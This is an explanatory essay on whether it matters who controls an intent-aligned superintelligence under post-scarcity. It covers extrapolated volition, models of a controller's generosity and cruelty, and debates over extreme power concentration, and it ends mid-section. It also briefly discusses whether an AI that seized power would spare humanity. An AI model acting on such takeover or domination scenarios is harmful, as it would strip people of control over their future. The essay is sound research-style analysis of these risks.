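# Would it matter who controls an aligned superintelligence in a world of abundance?

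## The question and the terms it depends on

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Suppose two worlds are alike except that in one a superintelligence obeys Ruth, a district nurse who worries about her patients after hours, and in the other it obeys Conrad, a hotel owner who likes to win and remembers every slight. Both machines can cure diseases, design factories that build more factories, and defeat anyone who tries to take them away. How different are the two worlds after a thousand years?

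Some writers answer that most people's lives would hardly differ under Ruth or Conrad, because the machines can produce almost anything at almost no cost and either of them would give everyone a wonderful life. Others answer that the values of the person in charge would decide almost everything, including whether they abuse people, discard them or treat them well, and how much of the possible good is achieved. Part of this disagreement is real, and part comes from people using the same words for different things.

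Ruth and Conrad are *controllers*. A controller is the person, group, company or state whose wishes a superintelligence carries out. Nobody holds comparable power today. Hadshar (2025) points out in *Extreme power concentration* that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, that no country earns more than a quarter of world output, and that no company earns as much as 1%. Hadshar worries that advanced AI could concentrate power far beyond anything seen so far.

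The story assumes *post-scarcity*, a state in which producing material goods for everyone takes a negligible share of the available resources. Conrad may want a great deal for himself, but housing, feeding and curing eight billion people would use so little of his machines' output that he wouldn't notice. Some things would still be scarce. Rank, for example, is a *positional good*, one whose worth lies in having more of it than others, and no amount of production can make everybody the most admired person on Earth. Post-scarcity also means only that Conrad could provide for everyone, and the dispute is about whether he would.

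### Obeying a person, or acting on good values

"Obedient" is a loose word. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), gives a more precise term, calling an AI, A, aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called this property intent alignment. It concerns motive, so an assistant who buys apples because it believes H likes them is still aligned even if H in fact prefers oranges. The definition also doesn't cover working out which goals are right. A superintelligence would seldom misjudge what its controller wants, so an *intent-aligned* superintelligence is one that reliably does what its controller wants or instructs, whatever that is.

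A *value-aligned* system acts on good values of its own, even against its controller's wishes. If Conrad orders his machine to ruin a man who insulted him, an intent-aligned machine will do it, perhaps after checking that he is sure. A value-aligned machine will refuse, as it would if Ruth gave the order. Who controls a superintelligence therefore matters mainly if it is intent-aligned, because neither Ruth nor Conrad could override a value-aligned one.

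Who controls a superintelligence still matters somewhat if it is aligned to good values rather than to someone's intent. Somebody has to choose which values count as good before it starts running, and Conrad might choose his own if he were the builder. Some writers, however, expect the intent-aligned case. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd (2026) thinks it fairly likely that developers will align the first human-level AIs to someone's intent or instructions, and so fairly likely that one person or a small group will have power over a superintelligence.

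Christiano admits that the definition has a gap, because "what H wants" is even harder to pin down than "trying". Conrad wants revenge tonight. He might not want it next week, and after fifty years of thinking about his life he might be ashamed that he ever did. The definition leaves open whether the machine serves what he wants now or what he would want after that reflection, and much of the optimism about controllers depends on it serving the latter.

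### What a person would want on reflection

The standard account of that later Conrad comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk. It begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's *decision* and box B his *volition*, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

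In the harder example, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and must be stopped, but his real motive is hatred. He believes hatred never justifies killing, and if he felt less of it, he would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition. *Extrapolated volition* is what a person or group would want if they knew more, thought longer and had grown wiser, and it includes their wish to be better people.

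A volition constructed this way can end up far from the person's present wishes. Yudkowsky calls a volition short-distance if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it, medium-distance if agreement would take long education and argument, and long-distance if the present self would find it incomprehensible. Predictions of what the person would want can also vary widely, and the person's wishes can contradict each other. For these reasons he wanted the system to heed a distant "no" more readily than a distant "yes".

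Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the system would extrapolate what all of humankind would want, including how people would influence one another, and act where the results agreed. Agreement would depend on how strong and settled preferences were as well as how many people held them, so a strong, settled preference among 10% of people might block a weak, muddled one among 60%. He called this an "initial dynamic", a first step meant to find out what arrangement people would want next. They could then replace it with something else entirely.

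Yudkowsky gives two reasons why programmers shouldn't simply write down what they themselves think best. The first is that moral views improve over time. Slavery once seemed normal to the people who lived with it, and some present custom will probably look as bad to our descendants. Programmers who build in their favourite principles would also build in their mistakes, with no way to undo them. The second is that programmers are "ordinary shmucks" with no claim to a larger vote than anyone else.

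Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over who builds the machine. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled, cautious and afraid of getting it wrong, advising an atheist American Jew who is writing a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. The best advice they could hope to see him take is to distrust his present self, extrapolate a wiser one, and include the whole world. Yudkowsky takes that advice himself and thinks the al-Qaeda programmers are equally bound by it. When a reader asked why the future shouldn't go to the wisest few instead, he answered that someone would first have to define wisdom, and that programmers who did so would be taking over the world by proxy.

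These reasons don't apply equally to Ruth and Conrad. The points about fairness and fighting would hold even if carrying out all of Conrad's wishes turned out very well. Only the point about moral growth is a reason to expect a worse world when one person's present values settle things. So a reader can accept Yudkowsky's whole case against private control and still doubt that who is in control makes much difference to how people end up living.

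Yudkowsky also acknowledged that extrapolation might not protect people. He called it "a real possibility" that only a fifth of humanity is nice, or would become so on reflection, and that the other four-fifths would vote to let anyone with computing power do as they please with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. His safeguard was a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could stop the process but not steer it.

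By 2026, writers were applying the abbreviation "CEV" to individuals. Oliver Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, asks what Putin would do with the world if he had no rivals and could make himself wiser. The 2004 version extrapolates humankind, so billions of other people's objections count against one man's cruelty, but extrapolating Conrad alone removes that check. Intent alignment also doesn't require Conrad to ask for any extrapolation. Yudkowsky had already considered a genie that warns Fred his wish is dangerous, is told to stop talking back, and grants the wish. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between committing murder with a genie bottle and committing it with a bullet.

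### Three yardsticks

Asking how different the two worlds are can mean at least three things, and people who argue about controllers often slide between them.

One is how well the people now alive would live. Most readers probably think of this first, since it includes them.

Control could also matter by affecting how much of the value of the best feasible future humanity achieves. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, defines a scale for this. Extinction scores 0, and the best feasible future, defined as the one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. A future scores 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a 50-50 gamble between those two, and the essay calls any future that scores 0.5 or more "mostly great".

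The remaining measure is the chance of a very bad outcome. The extreme case is an *s-risk*, a risk of suffering far greater than any in history. Such an outcome would fall well below zero on Forethought's scale.

On the first morning, Ruth and Conrad both tell their machines to look after everybody, and the machines do. Ruth later wonders what the rest of the universe is for, lets other people debate it, and sends out ships based on what they conclude. Conrad likes to be able to see what he owns, so he keeps humanity inside the Milky Way and leaves everything else empty. He also never quite lets go of his grudges. No ship can cross even our own galaxy in a thousand years, but which ships leave can be settled in that time.

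| Yardstick | Ruth's world | Conrad's world | Difference the controller makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of people now alive | Long, healthy, rich | Long, healthy, rich | Small |
| Share of the best feasible future | More than half | At most one 20-billionth | Enormous |
| Chance of a very bad outcome | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | Fifty-fold |

The odds in the bottom row and Ruth's score in the middle row are invented. Conrad's score comes from Forethought's count of 20 billion galaxies within reach and the premise that value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use. On that premise, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would capture only one 20-billionth of the possible value. The premise is open to serious dispute, and without it the gap in the middle row would be much smaller. The table shows only that "everyone would be fine under Conrad" and "almost everything would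 be lost under Conrad" can both be true.

A future worth a tiny fraction of the best feasible one could still be far better than the present, and all the joy in it would be real. Moorhouse makes this point in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* to warn against taking a very low score to mean a bleak future. The people in Conrad's galaxy have nothing to complain about, and they may never notice that anything is missing.

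Low-probability disasters need their own row because they can be overlooked in the other two. Moorhouse says that he and MacAskill left negative futures out of their essays to keep the argument focused, and that they do not consider such futures very unlikely. Herd estimates a 90 to 99% chance of good to very good outcomes if one person gains lasting control of a superintelligence, and a 1 to 10% chance of very bad ones. By "good" he means, roughly, that the inhabitants and many thoughtful people today would approve, which is closer to the table's top row than to its middle one.

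Herd's range is wider than it looks, because the level of risk determines how bad the bad outcome must be to cancel out the expected value of the good one. At a 10% risk, it has to be only nine times as bad as the good outcome is good. At 1%, it has to be ninety-nine times as bad. One commenter under Habryka's essay judged the gamble on Putin to be worse than extinction, and pictured a selfish ruler who puts most of the universe in storage to prolong his own life and keeps a small circle of people at his mercy. Such a ruler would do badly on all three yardsticks even without a grand ideology.

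### What the question takes for granted

The question rests on two large assumptions. The first is that alignment works. Yudkowsky argued in 2004 that until someone solves the technical problem, the builder's intentions don't affect the result. In his example, terrorists who failed to solve it would tile the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an and well-meaning academics who failed would tile it with tiny smiley faces, but everyone would be dead either way. The difference between Ruth and Conrad therefore matters only if their machines do what they intend. A LessWrong post, *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, also assumes that alignment works and argues that whoever runs the systems would still have immense power, because AI gradually removes the need for other people.

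The second supposition is that abundance arrives and the controller holds it. Otherwise, Conrad would have to give up something he'd notice to feed everyone, and the record of past rulers would apply to him much more directly.

Writers who grant both suppositions take four positions, and they do not all judge outcomes by the same standard. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), and the essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* hold that generosity requires so little sacrifice amid abundance that most people would do well even under oligarchs or a dictator. Alexander's worst case for his readers is a terraformed moon. Herd and Habryka hold that most people, including many bad rulers, would come to want good things once they had safety and time to reflect. The pseudonymous writer cousin_it,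 who debated Herd in 2026, expects terrible outcomes because great power over others leads to abuse even when the ruler has nothing material to gain from it. Forethought holds that even if everyone gets most of what they want for themselves, the future could still fall far short of what humanity might have achieved.

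## The argument that generosity becomes almost free

Scott Alexander wrote his January 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten for well-off people in Silicon Valley who were afraid of joining a "permanent underclass". They expected AI to make human work worthless, freezing everyone's wealth and leaving a few oligarchs permanently on top. Alexander thinks most futures end in either annihilation or plenty for everybody, with only "a tiny shoreline" in between where oligarchs capture everything. He tells his readers that they will be fine even then. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, so the worst they can expect is "owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies."

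The tone is playful, but the arithmetic is correct. Alexander elsewhere says our galaxy has 400 billion stars. A tenth of them would be five stars for each of the eight billion people alive. Someone who owned a thousand such galaxies could give everyone five stars with one ten-thousandth of the total.

### How small a gift would do

Alexander gives figures for this argument in a follow-up, *Open Thread 415*. If AI makes the economy 100 times bigger, 1% of it will equal everything the world produces today. If people colonise the solar system and the economy grows a million-fold, 0.0001% will equal the same amount. In the United States, about 2% of income now goes through charity and another 25% through government. Charity at that 2% rate would come to twice today's world output in the first case and 20,000 times today's output in the second. Savings would help too, since $25,000 in shares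 would become $2.5 million after hundredfold growth. But Alexander expects some people to have a very bad time if they lose their jobs before the growth arrives.

Charity, taxes and savings would not all survive if one person controlled the superintelligence. Taxes need a government that can make rich people pay, and savings need somebody to enforce ownership. In *on owning galaxies*, the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen doubts that anybody would enforce it. He points out that force has always stood behind property, and that the Aztecs' title to their gold did not stop the Spanish from taking it. Alexander replied in the comments that policymakers and the people who run AI companies are rich and have a stake in the existing order, and that a revolution would be hard to stage in the middle of such a transition. That may be right while courts and boards can still restrain whoever runs the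 AI. But if Conrad's machines can defeat anyone, he can ignore share certificates and tax laws, and everyone else depends on what he chooses to give.

Alexander was more guarded a year earlier, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025). He was answering an essay that predicted permanent inequality, partly on the grounds that rich countries share their wealth to get an educated workforce, which AI would make unnecessary. Alexander gave eight reasons to doubt this prediction. He thought it fairly likely, for example, that voters would tax immortal unemployed plutocrats. He also noted that there are only about 3,000 billionaires for those 400 billion stars, and sketched three ways they might settle the galaxy. They could all move to one luxurious world and leave everyone else to live among equals. Each could become god-king of a planet and compete for subjects by offering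 better living conditions. Or they could leave the poor on Earth and fill the galaxy with their own descendants or people they had designed.

Alexander considers most of these outcomes benign, but they offer very different protection to someone alive now. Competition between god-kings helps subjects only if there are several kings and people can leave, so it wouldn't help people under a single controller. In the third future, Alexander expects the plutocrats to treat their descendants well. The poor on Earth would be "a rounding error" in the galaxy's population, so the average person would live well whatever happened on Earth.

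A commenter under Rose Hadshar's *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* set out the argument in steps that don't depend on taxes or property law:

1. AI will bring wealth beyond anything people can now imagine.
2. More than zero people are more than zero altruistic.
3. Some of them will probably end up with a considerable portion of the wealth and power.
4. They will give up a sliver of it, perhaps a millionth, rather than watch the largest humanitarian catastrophe in history.

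The third step is much more likely to hold with many owners than with one. Suppose half of the people who might end up rich care slightly about strangers and the other half don't care at all. If ten of them, picked at random, divide the world between them, the chance that at least one cares is above 99.9%. If one of them gets everything, the chance is 50%. So for a single controller, the argument requires that nearly everyone who might end up in charge cares at least a little, rather than just "more than zero" of them.

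Christiano thinks most people would spend a trillionth of their resources on helping others. He was commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by the AI researcher Nate Soares, and they disagreed about whether an AI that had seized power would spare humanity. Christiano based his argument on how people behave. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he argued that most human societies would spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, including helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods whom people are fairly sure don't exist. If he is right, a controller who wouldn't spend a trillionth of his resources on eight billion living people would be very unusual.

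### A barely generous controller

A small model shows how far a trillionth goes. Conrad has resources R to split between himself and N other people. He keeps c, and the others get x₁, x₂ and so on. He chooses the split that makes this sum as large as possible:

ln(c) + w × (ln x₁ + ln x₂ + … + ln x_N)

The logarithm, ln, makes every doubling of a share count the same, so going from one house to two pleases Conrad as much as going from a thousand to two thousand. The number w is the weight he puts on a stranger. If w is one trillionth, doubling the shares of a trillion strangers would matter to him as much as doubling his own.

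At the best split, Conrad can't gain by moving one more watt in either direction. An extra watt is worth 1/c to him if he keeps it and w/x if he gives it to somebody who already has x. Setting those equal gives x = wc. The shares must also add up to R, so each person receives

x = wR / (1 + Nw)

Now let R be the Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, with N at eight billion and w at one trillionth. Nw is then 0.008, so Conrad cares less about all of humanity combined than about 1% of his own interests. He gives away only 0.8% of the Sun's output, but each person still gets about 380 trillion watts, which is about nineteen times the roughly 20 trillion that all of humanity uses today.

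Abundance hasn't made Conrad any kinder, though. The fraction he gives away is Nw / (1 + Nw), which doesn't depend on R. He would give away 0.8% whether he owned one hotel or a star, so the amount he gives grows only because he owns more.

According to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, people tend to spend a fixed share of their resources on causes they care about, and rarely raise it when they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought. The very rich don't seem to give a much larger share either. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) puts billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income.

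Forethought uses the billionaires' 6% as evidence against the hope that people who are rich enough will spend nearly everything on doing good. That hope rests on the idea that most people's selfish wants run out quickly and their altruistic ones more slowly. Alexander's claim is far more modest and holds even if people give no more than 6%. Divided among eight billion people, $50 billion is about $6 each, too little to change anyone's life. After million-fold growth, the same 6% would be over $6 million each, every year.

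The model does bias the result towards generosity in one way. As a person's share shrinks towards zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so Conrad places infinite value on giving somebody their first small amount. Any w above zero therefore guarantees a gift. But real people already own something, and Conrad may feel no urgency about adding to it.

An easy fix is to suppose that everyone starts with 2,500 watts of their own, about the present average, and that Conrad cares about each person's total, including what he gives them. He now gives nothing until wc is more than 2,500 watts. If w is one trillionth, he has to control about 125 times the energy humanity uses today before he gives anything. A very rich person today is nowhere near that threshold. With $170 billion and the same w, he would want to top strangers up only if they had less than 17 cents. A controller of the Sun would have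 150 billion times the threshold amount, and would still give if w were as low as 10⁻²³.

In this version, abundance turns a man who gives nothing into one who gives a great deal, without any change in his character. The less he cares about others, the richer he must be before he starts giving, and if he doesn't care at all (w = 0), he never gives.

### Why the floor matters more than the average

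Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn reached much the same conclusion in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), before Alexander wrote about moons. They imagine an official who cares mostly about shoppers and very slightly about animals. She allows factory farming while the country is poor, because it makes meat cheap, but discourages it once the country is rich enough. An official who cares more about animals would discourage it sooner, but in a rich enough country the two would have the same policy. An official with no concern for animals would keep allowing it however rich the country became.

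They also give figures for people. Suppose the economy grew until 5% of it could pay everybody on Earth $40,000 a year and provide superb health care. World output would have to rise 50- to 75-fold, or about six doublings. Or suppose one state became so rich that 0.1% of its output could give the whole world an excellent quality of life. It might then matter little whether the state gave 0.1%, 1% or 10%, but it would matter enormously that it gave more than zero. They conclude that reducing the chance of zero altruism would then take priority over raising the average amount. They call this goal "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a tiny positive quantity.

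Bostrom and colleagues suggest making generosity more likely in advance, either by spreading influence among many people with different values or by making sure that anyone with overwhelming power is at least slightly generous. They do not predict that a controller will be magnanimous.

They also limit the idea to wants that go unmet only because of their cost, and that nobody directly opposes. Under Conrad, food, housing and medicine qualify. He has nothing against people being healthy, so he may as well allow it once the cost to him is too small to notice. But if the people in his galaxy want to vote him out or publish jokes about him, he objects to those things in themselves, and growth won't make him object less. So even where the argument works, it covers only what Conrad can buy for people, which leaves out many of the things they want from a ruler.

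*Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, applies similar arithmetic to a moral conflict. They expect that people could one day build conscious software that gets far more wellbeing out of each unit of resources than a human can. Someone who wanted to maximize total wellbeing would give everything to those minds and let humans die out. Shulman and Bostrom consider instead giving the digital minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. That split would be 99.99% as good for total wellbeing as giving the digital minds everything, and by ordinary human standards it might be over 90% as good as humans keeping everything. If the resources were one Sun, 0.01% would give each living person nearly five trillion watts, about a quarter of what all of humanity uses now. Even a controller devoted to a single cause could therefore spare people while giving up almost nothing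 the cause could use, provided he still wanted to spare them.

### Wants that never run out

Conrad's wants in the model are fairly easy to satisfy. His utility is logarithmic, so each further star adds less than the one before, although the total never levels off. The argument is strongest if his wants are fully *satiable*, meaning that a limited amount meets them and more adds little. He would then take what he needs, and even the faintest goodwill would determine where the rest goes.

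A controller's wants may not be like that. Forethought gives examples of selfish wants that grow in step with resources. Somebody might want 2,000 years of bliss, or 2,000 blissful copies of himself, twice as much as 1,000. Others might want to collect galaxies for their own sake, or to have ever more shrines to their own image.

To see how this changes the gifts, we can replace ln(c) with c/k, where k is the amount of resources that adds one unit to Conrad's satisfaction, however much he already has. An extra watt in his own hands is then always worth 1/k, so the best split gives each person x = wk, which doesn't depend on the size of his empire. Once he has enough to give everyone that amount, he keeps all further growth.

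The table keeps w at one trillionth and shows what each person would get, in units of the power that all of humanity uses today.

| What Conrad wants for himself | If he controls one star | If he controls a billion stars |
|---|---|---|
| A small fixed amount and nothing more | 2,400 | 2.4 trillion |
| More, with every doubling as good as the last | 19 | 19 billion |
| More, with every star as good as the last | 19 | 19 |
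| More copies of himself, each as good as the last and running on 100 watts | Practically nothing | Practically nothing |

In the last row, each person gets a ten-billionth of a watt. Conrad is exactly as benevolent there as in the other rows, but he can always turn another 100 watts into another copy of himself, and he values that as much as a trillion strangers nearly tripling their shares. A collector of stars leaves room for everyone else because the units he wants are so much larger.

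Forethought's own model of such a person gives the same result. In it, a dictator has $100 trillion to spend on basic comforts (which soon lose their appeal), simulations of himself, and a good that everyone in society values a little. He values a dollar's worth of simulations five billion times as much as a dollar's worth of the shared good, so he spends $400 on basics, the rest on simulations, and nothing on the shared good. Making him richer doesn't change this, because he still prefers to spend each extra dollar on simulations.

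Forethought also argue that very rich people will soon satisfy their limited wants, so any unlimited want they have will determine most of their spending. This is a problem for the optimists, who use the same reasoning to argue that faint benevolence is enough because wealth will satisfy every want that competes with it. Enough wealth would make a faint wish for more copies of oneself just as influential, and copies can use up far more than eight billion people need to be comfortable. An unlimited moral goal could crowd people out too, if the controller put no separate weight on the people already alive.

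It is hard to say how common unlimited selfish wants are, because nobody has ever been able to act on one at that scale. Billionaires spend money on themselves, but none has yet had the option of running a copy of himself on 100 watts. Many people would surely find a trillion copies of themselves pointless, and they belong in the upper rows of the table.

### No goodwill, or ill will

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky attacked a cruder version of this argument, which held that AIs with the whole solar system to use would leave Earth alone. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the $170 billion belonging to the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault is $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 merely because he wouldn't miss it. Yudkowsky writes that Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted to,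 but whether he would buy it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Even if Arnault spent his money at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about two billion payments, and there are many more than two billion things he could spend it on.

The comparison is exact for a mind with no interest in people, the only kind Yudkowsky meant it for, but it is too pessimistic for a human controller. The $77 in the example would go to one person, whereas Earth's sunlight keeps everyone alive, so the equivalent would be asking Arnault to spend $77 once to save the whole human race. It is hard to imagine him refusing. In the model, a controller who gives each stranger a trillionth of the weight he gives himself gives away 0.8% of the Sun's light, millions of times more than falls on Earth.

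Yudkowsky is right, however, that a low price is not enough by itself to make someone generous, and Conrad may put different weights on different strangers. If he does, each person's share is Conrad's own share multiplied by the wehe puts on that person. He might feel faint goodwill towards most of humanity and none towards a people he has never thought about, or has learned to regard as vermin. The average weight across humanity would still be positive, but millions of people would get nothing.

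Some weights may be negative. Conrad would enjoy knowing that the man who insulted him was suffering. Suppose he puts the same tiny weight on harming this man that he puts on helping a stranger, and that harm, like help, takes resources. Under the same formula, he would then set aside 380 trillion watts for making one man miserable. Today he wouldn't act on so weak a grudge, but abundance reduces the sacrifice required for cruelty exactly as it does for kindness. Christiano made the general point in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*: when the sacrifice is this small, even tiny preferences in either direction will determine what happens. Old grudges alone are enough to make the sign of the weight matter, and whether absolute power also creates a wish to dominate is a separate question.

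### Staying ahead of other people

Conrad's wish to come first, in rank or some other positional good, is a much more ordinary motive that creates a similar danger. Whether it hurts anyone depends on what coming first means to him.

A controller who only wants the top rank can give everyone a star, keep the rest of the galaxy, and still be the richest person by a factor of billions. A single controller with secure power can more easily be this generous than several rivals, who might use up any surplus trying to outdo one another. Forethought gives the example of a person who must have more galaxy-sized art installations than his competitor.

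The result changes if the controller enjoys the size of the gap between his wealth and other people's. The model can include this as a term for how far his share exceeds the typical share of everyone else, measured in doublings, with weight p. Each gift then pleases him a little because he is benevolent and annoys him a little because it narrows his lead. The weight on each stranger's share falls from w to w − p/N. With N at eight billion and w at one trillionth, which seemed ample without this term, the weight turns negative once p exceeds 0.8%. So even a very ordinary taste for being ahead, 1% as strong as his taste for wealth itself, would make him prefer other people poor. A more benevolent controller could have a stronger taste for being ahead and still want to give, because the limit on p is always N times w.

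The people who receive the gifts might also compare themselves with others. Alexander concedes in *Open Thread 415* that a neighbour with "a 20% bigger moon" could bother someone for ever. He answers that wealth is only one source of standing, and that Dolly Parton and Malala Yousafzai have kinds of status that money doesn't measure. This is a reasonable answer for the reader he had in mind, who is choosing between a start-up and a more interesting life. It doesn't help people whose ruler prefers everyone else to be poor, because other kinds of status don't make up for a lack of food.

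Some positional goods are also places where people live. In his 2025 essay, Alexander expects land on Earth and artefacts from before the superintelligence to become prestige goods, and he doesn't find it especially malign that some people will own more of them. That seems right about antique furniture, but a controller might want the Amalfi coast. There is only one, however many moons Conrad's machines can build, and the people who live there might not regard a moon as fair compensation.

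### A reserve on Earth

Hadshar found all four steps of the commenter's argument plausible, and said she doesn't mainly expect concentrated power to end with everyone dead. But she still expected a future much less good than it could have been. She thought the last step was more likely to leave humans with Earth as a nature reserve than to lead to a fair division of the stars.

Life on the reserve could be very comfortable. Earth receives more than 20 million watts of sunlight per person, thousands of times what the average person uses today. But humanity would hold less than one part in two billion of a single star's output, and somebody else would decide what to do with the rest. Hadshar and Alexander agree about how people now alive would probably live, but differ on whether that is enough. Showing that the giver would barely notice the gift can't settle that disagreement, because a gift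 that small also leaves him in control of nearly everything.

Hadshar also worried about who would control the wealth. Some altruists refuse to use the methods that ruthless people use to gain power, so they may drop out of the contest before the wealth arrives. The winners would then be less generous than people in general, and there might be nobody left to represent certain values. Christiano's observation about human societies is weaker evidence about a group selected this way, although feeding and housing everybody would require so little concern for others that most of the group could still have enough.

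The gift must also last. Shulman and Bostrom think it is easy to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do very well, but much harder to ensure that neither side later tramples the other. A controller poses the same difficulty. As long as the machines obey Conrad, he can take back every moon he gives, and he might do so if he stopped caring even once. If the chance of that is 1% in any century, it is about 10% over a thousand years and 63% over ten thousand. He could remove the danger by ordering his machines to protect people's homes even against his own later orders, but that would mean giving up some of his power as well as the moons.

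## The argument that most rulers would come to want good things

Abundance doesn't help people whose ruler has no goodwill towards them, so the optimists also need to explain what rulers want. In 2026, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that even a notorious ruler would probably want good things if he could think for long enough under ideal conditions. Seth Herd argued the same year that a real ruler would grow kinder over time because he would have nothing left to fear.

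### What Habryka compares Putin with

Habryka wrote *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* quickly in April 2026 and said he hoped someone else would make the case better. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry on Yudkowsky's proposal, describes extrapolating what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, thought as fast as it did, knew themselves perfectly, and had more self-control or ability to modify themselves. Habryka also imagines Putin having everything he wanted and no rivals to fear.

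Habryka denies that being a dictator, a ruthless chief executive or a scammer makes someone's extrapolated values worse than those of a random non-human mammal, or of a current chatbot left to itself. He expects most animals and most AI systems to end up wanting things very far from what we value, even as they become wiser, and he allows that humans might also diverge radically from each other.

He concedes that his own extrapolated values would serve him better than Putin's. But he objects to people who fear a bad winner so much that they accept a higher risk of a universe with nothing of value in it. He thinks the contest is "much better to be won by someone, rather than no one."

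That is a fairly low bar, since a future can be much better than extinction and still fall far short of the best feasible one. Habryka imagines a universe of fulfilled beings who are happy in specifically human ways, but says they might be copies of the ruler, his children, or strange new minds. His argument therefore gives only an indirect answer to how people alive today would fare under Putin.

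### The man and the job

Habryka grants that people at the top of autocracies are probably worse than average, but he thinks the climb selects much more for competence than for evil. He guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil, which would take little selection. Russia has about 144 million people, and narrowing them down to one person means halving that number 27 times. Narrowing them down to the worst tenth takes a little over three halvings. So even if only the worst tenth of Russians could ever have got Putin's job, about 24 of the 27 halvings would be left for skill, connections and luck.

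He also thinks people exaggerate how evil their enemies are. People tend to believe that foreign leaders are wicked and their own are just, which can't be true in every country. They assume that a man who is evil in one way is evil in all ways, and true-crime podcasts attract listeners by making criminals sound more depraved than they were.

Habryka thinks much of the remaining cruelty comes from what rulers must do to stay in power. He draws on *The Dictator's Handbook*, by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith. A ruler who depends on a small circle of supporters has to buy them off, crush his rivals and keep everyone else down, whatever he would prefer. Habryka doubts that Putin enjoys faking elections or disposing of disloyal generals. Putin probably does enjoy being adored, but his admirers don't have to suffer to adore him, and Habryka guesses that their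 suffering slightly spoils it for him.

Two commenters under the post doubted that a ruler's character can be neatly separated from the demands of holding power. One argued that people reach the top largely by being good at stopping rivals from joining forces. On this view, Stalin's paranoia was how he prevented a palace coup, so without it he would have been a different person. The other thought that people who practise ruthlessness for years often come to value it, and would defend it even when they no longer needed it.

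Habryka replied that ordinary moral reflection works against this. People get bored, imagine how their lives might have gone differently, and try not to cling to attitudes they picked up by accident. That seems right about habits a person fell into, but less convincing about traits he is proud of. A ruler who thinks ruthlessness won him control of the world has some reason to be proud of it.

Habryka's positive argument is that ordinary attachments would guide most of what rulers like Putin and Xi Jinping built once they no longer had to fight for their positions. Both men have friends. They probably spend most of their days on mundane concerns, they almost certainly love some people and wish them well, and they share most people's sense of what is beautiful. If they are patriots, they also want their countries to prosper.

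### Whether cruelty would spread as far as kindness

Some cruelty might survive all this. Habryka argues that it would stay small compared with the good the same ruler would do.

A ruler who reshaped galaxies for some purpose of his own might fill them with suffering minds as a by-product, just as animals suffer in factory farms because people want cheap meat. Habryka thinks this worry underrates how far a superintelligence could optimise. The ideal cow for producing meat is a mass of muscle and fat cells that grows without a brain. Suffering probably exists because it was useful in evolution, so a mind designed from scratch for another purpose wouldn't inherit it. If suffering did turn out to be useful, a ruler who cared even very slightly about avoiding it would have his machines find a way around it.

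One commenter pointed out that Habryka applies this reasoning only to bad things. If a ruler has to care about the full depth of his victims' inner lives before they can really suffer, then by the same reasoning he has to care just as much about his subjects' inner lives before they can really be happy. A ruler who wants cheering crowds might get crowds that cheer perfectly and feel nothing. Such a future would be close to zero on Forethought's scale rather than negative, but it would hardly be good. Habryka's point about friends partly answers this, since people usually want those they love to be happy and not just to look it, but it is a weaker answer for the crowds.

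The other worry is that some rulers would hate their enemies enough to torture them for ever, which Habryka calls the strongest argument he has heard against his view. He replies that a ruler could torment thousands of enemies on the old Earth for eternity. That would be horrible, but there could still be billions of worlds full of happy people elsewhere. To outweigh that happiness, the ruler would have to create new people to torture, such as trillions of copies of one enemy. Habryka thinks this would take an odd combination of beliefs and a fanaticism that is hard to reconcile with running a country, which requires a largely intact mind.

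The same could be said of Conrad and the man who insulted him. However badly Conrad treats him, the man is only one person.

Thane Ruthenis, the commenter who would prefer extinction to rule by Putin, pointed out that this works only if the ruler fills the universe with happy people. If he leaves most of it unused, the people he terrorises will be a large share of everyone alive, and there will be no distant billions whose happiness could outweigh their suffering. Habryka answered that nearly everyone wants children and grandchildren, which would eventually fill the universe. But that requires the ruler to let them leave, and Conrad might love his children and still want to keep them all where he can see them.

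### Cruelty for its own sake

Ruthenis also thought Habryka was wrong about what tyrants enjoy. Plenty of people like having power over others and get a thrill from terrorising them that they wouldn't get from being adored. Others like having a group that everyone is allowed to be cruel to. Such a person's ideal world might include people who exist in order to suffer.

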